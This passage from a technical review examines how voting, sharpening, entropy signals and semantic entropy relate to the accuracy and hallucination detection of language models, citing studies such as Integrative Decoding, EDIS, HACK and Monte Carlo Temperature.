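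Voting helps less when wrong answers tend to be the same, and on factual questions they often can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Including weak models in the vote may account for some of the gap, but voting also can't select the right answer when more models choose the same wrong one.

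Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make wrong answers more varied. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which changes neither the weights nor the sampling settings. If $n$ of the samples for a problem are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the chance that two wrong samples agree is

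$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if three of four wrong samples agree, $C$ is 0.5. Turning reasoning on raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA, where two random wrong choices would agree a third of the time. The increase remained when Althoubi looked only at problems often answered incorrectly both with and without reasoning.

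This makes a false majority more likely on a hard problem, but reasoning also reduced the share of hard problems, those with fewer than half of the samples correct, from 37% to 14% on average. Across the models tested, a vote over eight samples eliminated about a quarter of the remaining errors on MATH500, with or without reasoning. Voting therefore remains useful for calculations, but it leaves the errors on which the samples agree.

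Attempts to vote only on suitable questions haven't solved this. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, choosing the best number of samples for each GPQA question in hindsight would have raised accuracy by 14 to 17 points over a single sample. But two practical rules, one based on agreement and one on entropy, scored within 0.2 points of always voting over 64 samples.

### Agreement in longer factual text

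Cheng and colleagues' Integrative Decoding extends the idea of agreement to biographies and other texts that an ordinary vote can't compare. It works one token at a time:

1. Sample several responses to the prompt.
2. For each response, make a new input that contains the prompt, the response, and a request to answer the prompt again.
3. Run the model on all the inputs at once and add up the log-probabilities that each gives to every possible next token.
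4. Add the token with the highest total to the answer, append it to all the inputs, and repeat.

If three of four earlier drafts give a character's birth month as July and one gives May, most of the inputs containing those drafts will favour "July". The final text follows the drafts where they agree. The method always takes the top token, so the same drafts always produce the same output. The top token may differ from the one greedy decoding would have chosen.

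In one test, six models had to list five achievements of a computer scientist. The share of true statements rose for all six, by 1.1 to 15.4 points. For the Llama 3 model, the share rose from 26.6% to 42.0%, and the average number of true statements per scientist rose from 1.28 to 2.00. These figures imply that false statements fell from roughly 3.5 to 2.8 per scientist, so the model didn't improve just by making fewer statements. On TruthfulQA, the combined score rose by 3.7 to 11.2 points. The precision of document-length answers rose by only 0.6 to 2.2 points, but the answers contained more true facts.

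Cheng and colleagues also tested a simpler method that puts all the drafts in one prompt and asks the model to pick the most consistent one. It changed the share of true achievements by −0.7 to +5.0 points, so combining the drafts token by token usually worked better than selecting one. Some of the benefit may come from letting the model reread a draft before it answers, which changes the prompt as much as the decoding.

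These results are the best evidence in this group that an agreement method can make free-form factual text more accurate. However, the tasks let the model choose which facts to include. A model that remembers two of a scientist's achievements can mention those and leave out an invented one that appears in only one draft. A question about a birthday asks for one specific fact, so if most drafts give the same false date, Integrative Decoding will probably repeat it.

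## What models' confidence reveals about correct and false answers

Sharpening raises accuracy only if the answers a model assigns higher probability are more often correct. Researchers have tested this by comparing a model's entropy on correct and incorrect solutions, and by asking a model the same question several times. In mathematics, incorrect solutions usually come with more uncertainty. Factual answers follow the same pattern on average, but models give some false answers with high confidence, sometimes even when they have the correct fact stored.

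### Becoming more certain and more correct

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested whether certainty and correctness rise together. They paused each sampled solution at regular intervals and generated 16 continuations from every pause. They measured the model's entropy at that point by the spread of final answers, and the probability of the right answer by the share that were correct. The table shows the correlations between certainty and correctness for six models before and after instruction training. Positive numbers mean the two rose together.

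| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | MATH algebra, base | MATH algebra, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |

The tuned version had the higher correlation in every case. Training seems to cause the difference, since the Gemma-2-2B base model's correlation rose from negative to positive as the researchers trained it on worked GSM8K solutions. Scrambling the tokens of each partial solution cut the correlation for the tuned Qwen2.5-3B from 0.74 to about zero. Varying the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect in the four models tested.

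The correlation partly measures accuracy, though. Entropy falls whether a model settles on a right answer or a wrong one, so the average over many problems depends on how often the model is right. Nine of the sixteen models had negative scores on MATH, perhaps mainly because they often settled on wrong answers.

The length limit may also explain the oddest result, the −0.77 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. Solutions could have at most 600 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length, and the study treated all unreadable or missing answers as one extra answer. If more and more continuations reached the limit before giving an answer, entropy would have fallen without the model becoming more certain.

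### Unstable entropy in wrong solutions

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, looked at how entropy changes during a solution instead of at its average. Their score counts two kinds of instability. A burst is a rise in entropy of more than a threshold $\tau_b$ over the next $w$ tokens, and a rebound is a token whose entropy exceeds the lowest value so far by more than $\tau_r$:

$$S_{\text{burst}} = \sum_t \mathbb{1}\{H_{t+w} - H_t > \tau_b\}, \qquad S_{\text{rebound}} = \sum_t \mathbb{1}\{H_t - \min_{s<t} H_s > \tau_r\}$$

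The score is the average of the two counts, multiplied by one plus the variance of the entropy:

$$\text{EDIS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_{\text{burst}} + S_{\text{rebound}})\,(1 + \text{Var}(H))$$

The researchers also counted simple spikes, meaning changes in entropy of more than 0.7 from one token to the next. Wrong solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had 82 spikes on average and correct ones had 49, a ratio of 1.7. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct the averages were 134 and 37, a ratio of 3.6.

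A common measure of such a signal is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ones have 1. Over 26,356 solutions by the smaller model, EDIS had an AUROC of 0.804 and mean entropy had 0.673. Of the 10% of solutions with the lowest EDIS scores, 91% were correct, compared with 61% of the 10% with the lowest mean entropy.

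These figures probably make the score look better than it is. They pool four benchmarks and three temperatures, and both hard problems and high temperatures should produce more errors and more spikes. Length may also matter, because the counts are totals rather than rates. Early in most solutions, the model is almost certain of at least one token. After that, the lowest entropy so far is close to zero, so the rebound count is just the number of high-entropy tokens, which is higher in long solutions.

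EDIS also did well at choosing between solutions to the same problem, which is a fairer test. With the largest number of candidates, a vote weighted towards solutions with low EDIS got 60.6% of problems right on average, compared with 46.2% for an ordinary vote and 50.9% for a vote weighted by mean entropy. The EDIS-weighted vote did slightly worse than the ordinary vote on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. Keeping the 8 steadiest of 128 solutions raised average accuracy from 29.9% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but only from 58.8% to 62.2% for the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

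One wrong solution shown by Zhu and colleagues contains the stray fragment "cheduler" and some Thai characters, and the surrounding tokens have high entropy. If such stray text is common, EDIS is largely detecting solutions that became incoherent, and lowering the temperature would prevent many of the same errors. This fits the large gains on mathematics that weak base models get from sharpening.

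### A model that is equally certain when wrong

In *Think Just Enough*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) found almost no relationship between entropy and correctness in Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, they averaged entropy over the tokens in its first attempt at each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. The last column below is calculated from their effect sizes, assuming that entropy follows a bell curve for both correct and incorrect answers.

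| Model | Mean entropy, correct answers | Mean entropy, wrong answers | Chance that a wrong answer has the higher entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.242 | 0.255 | 55% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.403 | 0.558 | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.576 | 0.728 | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.864 | 1.025 | 70% |

The difference for Llama was not statistically significant (p = 0.230). A test with 198 questions could miss a small real difference, but it would almost certainly have detected one as large as those in the other three models.

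Sharma and Chopra attribute the contrast to reinforcement learning, which they say Llama 3.3 lacks in the advanced form used for reasoning models. One model is weak evidence for this, especially since it differs from the others in much more than its training. Reinforcement learning can't be necessary in general, because Gemma-2-2B acquired a positive correlation from worked solutions alone, although on much easier problems.

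### Why a strong correlation may not help decoding

Most of these studies compare answers to different questions, but a decoding method chooses between answers to the same question. Suppose a model always answers 50 questions correctly, and 50 others ask for birthdays it never learned, so it gives all 365 dates equal probability. Its entropy is zero on the known facts and 8.5 bits on the birthdays, so entropy separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Greedy decoding would remove all of that entropy, but about 50 answers would still be false.

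Differences in entropy between questions are also useful for deciding when to stop reasoning. Sharma and Chopra ended the reasoning early when entropy was low, which reduced token use by 25% to 50%. Accuracy stayed the same in most of their tests and fell by up to 2 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

Even a correlation among answers to one question doesn't establish that lowering entropy would improve them. A solution may have low entropy because the model found a sound approach, and making the model more certain of an unsound one wouldn't correct it. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues describe their results as associations and leave open whether changing entropy would change the outcome. Selecting solutions by EDIS is closer to a test of decoding, but it only picks from solutions the model has already produced. When Gao and colleagues lowered entropy through training, accuracy rose at first and then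 fell while entropy kept dropping.

### How often a repeated factual answer is right

When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, it asked models each question 100 times to test whether the answers they gave more often were more likely to be correct. They were for every model, and for o1-preview the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy. This is encouraging for sharpening, although much of the pattern could again come from differences between easy and hard questions.

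In the two-answer experiment by Kalai and colleagues, about 87% of the answers that Gemini 3 Pro gave twice were right, compared with about 72% of its single answers. Repetition is therefore good evidence that an answer is correct, but about 13% of the repeated answers were still wrong.

Repeated answers to easier questions show that a decoding method may have little room to reduce hallucination. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected six short answers to each of about 47,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, one from greedy decoding and five from sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were typical of the three models they tested.

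| Correct answers out of six | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 66.0% | 30.8% |
| One to five | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| None | 30.6% | 64.4% |

Outside the middle row, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0 could change whether the answer is marked correct on very few questions. Higher temperatures should give more mixed results, but probably not many more. The researchers also varied the temperature (up to 1.5), the number of samples and the prompt on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. On average, two set-ups classified 92% to 94% of the questions the same way, which helps explain why temperature barely affects recall scores.

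The bottom row includes both questions that get the same false answer six times and questions that get several different false answers. Lowering the temperature can make a model repeat one false answer instead of giving several, without changing any number in the table.

### Certain and wrong despite having the fact

Simhi and colleagues used the six answers to separate missing knowledge from a failure to use it. They assumed the model had the fact if all six were right and lacked it if all six were wrong. They then repeated the questions the model had got right with a different prompt, such as a request for help, a persona or an instruction to be accurate. They treated a false answer this time as a failure to use a fact the model had.

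Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland under the original prompt, but named the Arctic fox when the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate" was added. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, models made this kind of error on 4% to 6% of the questions they knew the answers to in TriviaQA and 7% to 14% in Natural Questions.

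To check the classification, the researchers used steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state to push it towards correct answers. Steering can't supply a fact the model doesn't have. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on facts the model seemed to have, but only 5% to 7% of errors on facts it seemed to lack. The gap supports the classification, though most errors remained in both cases.

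The researchers then measured how certain the models were when they got a known fact wrong. They used the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the hallucinations on known facts still counted as certain.

What counts as "certain" depends on the model. About a fifth of these hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. These high-certainty cases are also a small part of all errors. If a model can answer 66% of questions correctly, gets 5% of those wrong under a new prompt, and gives a fifth of those wrong answers with high certainty, such cases make up 0.7% of all questions. By comparison, the model gives no correct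 answer at all to about 30% of questions.

Knowledge and certainty together suggest what sharpening would do to a false answer.

| | The model is uncertain | The model is certain |
|---|---|---|
| It has the fact | The error becomes rarer if the right answer is still the likeliest | The error becomes slightly more frequent |
| It lacks the fact | Varied inventions become one repeated invention | The same false answer remains |

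Rewording the question doesn't reliably expose errors a model makes with high certainty, because they tend to recur across prompts. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the sets of these errors from two different prompts overlapped by 26% to 41%, compared with 5% to 14% for same-sized random sets of hallucinations. Methods that abstain when a model is uncertain also missed many of these errors, even where they did well on hallucinations in general. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations caught more of them.

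### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

A model that gives six wrong answers may still have stored the fact, because it might answer correctly if asked another way. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. For each fact, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's eight answers to either task, sampled at temperature 1, were right.

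The recall test consisted of four questions without supporting text, with two wordings in each direction. One direction might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and the other which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model had to be right more than half the time on all four.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. However, it directly recalled 63% of the stored rare facts and 85% of the stored popular ones.

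The definitions widen the gap between storage and recall. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving the right answer each time, whatever the task. It has a 59% chance of getting more than half of eight answers right, which counts as a pass. It would pass at least one of the two storage tasks 84% of the time, but all four recall questions only 12% of the time. Calderon and colleagues chose this contrast because they want "known" to mean that a model can answer however the question is put, and they report that their findings hold for other thresholds. Still, some of the "lost keys" are probably facts the model recalls unreliably rather than facts it can't reach.

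When models optimised for thinking could think before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. Thinking recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that the models hadn't stored, and some of those may have been good guesses or facts that the storage tasks missed.

Sharpening should recover fewer of the stored facts than thinking does. A model can fail the recall test even when the right answer is its most likely one, for example if that answer has a probability of 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each. Sharpening can recover such a fact, but it can't recover a fact if a wrong answer is the most likely. The published recovery rates don't distinguish these cases, so the share that sharpening could recover is unknown.

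Thinking can help in both cases because the extra text changes the probabilities of the answers. A model that first writes information about Manchester's music venues may then assign "Oasis" a higher probability than the band it would otherwise have named. Thinking doesn't seem to help by making sampling more varied, since the models optimised for thinking gave correct answers more consistently when they thought.

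Multiple-choice questions point to a similar limit on sharpening. GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the question reversed it. When the options were listed, the reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. The models could recognise answers that they failed to produce, but sharpening doesn't add the right answer to the prompt as listing the options does.

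The facts all come from Wikipedia, which is probably why the strongest models had stored nearly all of them. Other facts, such as a private person's birthday, may not be stored at all. The study also leaves out responses that gave no gradable answer, so it doesn't measure how thinking affects abstention.

### Detecting inventions by their meaning

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, detects confabulation by checking whether a model's answers agree in meaning:

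1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that "3 July" and "July 3rd" count as one answer.
3. Estimate the probability of each group, either from the model's probabilities or from the share of answers in the group.
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

A high value suggests that the model is making up its answer. A low value means only that the answers agree, and low temperatures make made-up answers agree too. Suppose a model doesn't know a person's birthday, which is in autumn. It gives 3 July a probability of 0.3, 15 June and 1 January 0.2 each, and ten other wrong dates 0.03 each. The table treats each date as a single token and shows five plausible samples at each temperature.

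| Temperature | Chance of 3 July | Five samples | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3 July, 15 June, 3 July, 1 January, 22 August | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3 July, 3 July, 15 June, 3 July, 1 January | 1.37 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 3 July, 3 July, 3 July, 3 July, 3 July | 0 |

Every answer in the table is false. All five samples would agree less than 1% of the time at temperature 1, but 84% of the time at 0.1. The invented date would then look like a fact the model had learned well.

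Very high temperatures cause the opposite problem, making known facts look invented. If a model gives the right date a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 364, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the right date's probability to 0.38. The best temperature for detection lies in between and depends on how the model spreads its probability.

### How temperature changes detection

Simhi and colleagues found more high-certainty hallucinations when they calculated semantic entropy from samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1. They show this only in a graph for the Mistral models, so the size of the effect is unclear, but it is in the direction we would expect from the birthday example.

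*Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) compared temperatures from 0.1 to 1 on four models and four sets of questions. No single temperature was best for semantic entropy. The best temperature for Falcon-40B was 0.6 on TriviaQA and 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, it was 1.0 on TriviaQA.

Their solution is to draw five answers at five temperatures, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 1. Across several detection methods, this gave an average AUROC 3.8% below that of the best fixed temperature for each model and dataset. The shortfall was 5.3% for a single temperature chosen from results on other models and datasets, and 5.9% for a temperature chosen at random. The true shortfalls are probably smaller, because the researchers picked each "best" temperature using the same test data. The loss can still be large for a particular model, as when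 Mistral-7B's AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.82 to 0.75.

The effect of temperature can also change direction with the dataset. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that combines measures of meaning with token probabilities. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, its AUROC fell from 0.70 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.46 at 1.2, slightly worse than chance. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it rose from 0.63 to 0.71 between the same temperatures. Each set had only about 200 questions, so the rise on HotpotQA could be noise, but the larger fall on AmbigQA is less likely to be.

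Different answers to an AmbigQA question can all be correct. For example, the dataset accepts 6, 7, 12 and 15 as the number of people on a criminal jury, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Extra variation may therefore only make false answers harder to detect. On HotpotQA, the share of questions whose samples all had the same meaning fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose, which gave the detector more disagreement to use.

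Sampling at temperature 1 doesn't guarantee that responses will disagree either. Pawar and colleagues drew ten responses per question at that temperature. Among the questions that models answered falsely, all ten responses were grouped as having the same meaning in 39% of cases on AmbigQA and 99% on a set of financial summaries, which makes their semantic entropy zero. With GPT-5.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy on the seven datasets ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, which is close to guessing.

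Part of this failure may come from how Pawar and colleagues grouped responses. They grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) and did not check whether the responses implied each other. Embeddings can be very similar for two financial summaries that differ in one figure, or for "December 15, 2022" and "December 15, 2021". Token probabilities sometimes helped when the meanings agreed, but in 21% to 56% of the cases where the responses formed a single group and were false, depending on the dataset, the model was more confident than it typically was when right.

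A system can use different temperatures for its answer and for detection. Cecere and colleagues judged correctness on a separate answer generated at a temperature of 0.1, while the samples for detection used temperatures up to 1. A user can therefore get a reproducible answer and still be warned when the other samples disagree with one another, though the system must generate several extra answers to each question.
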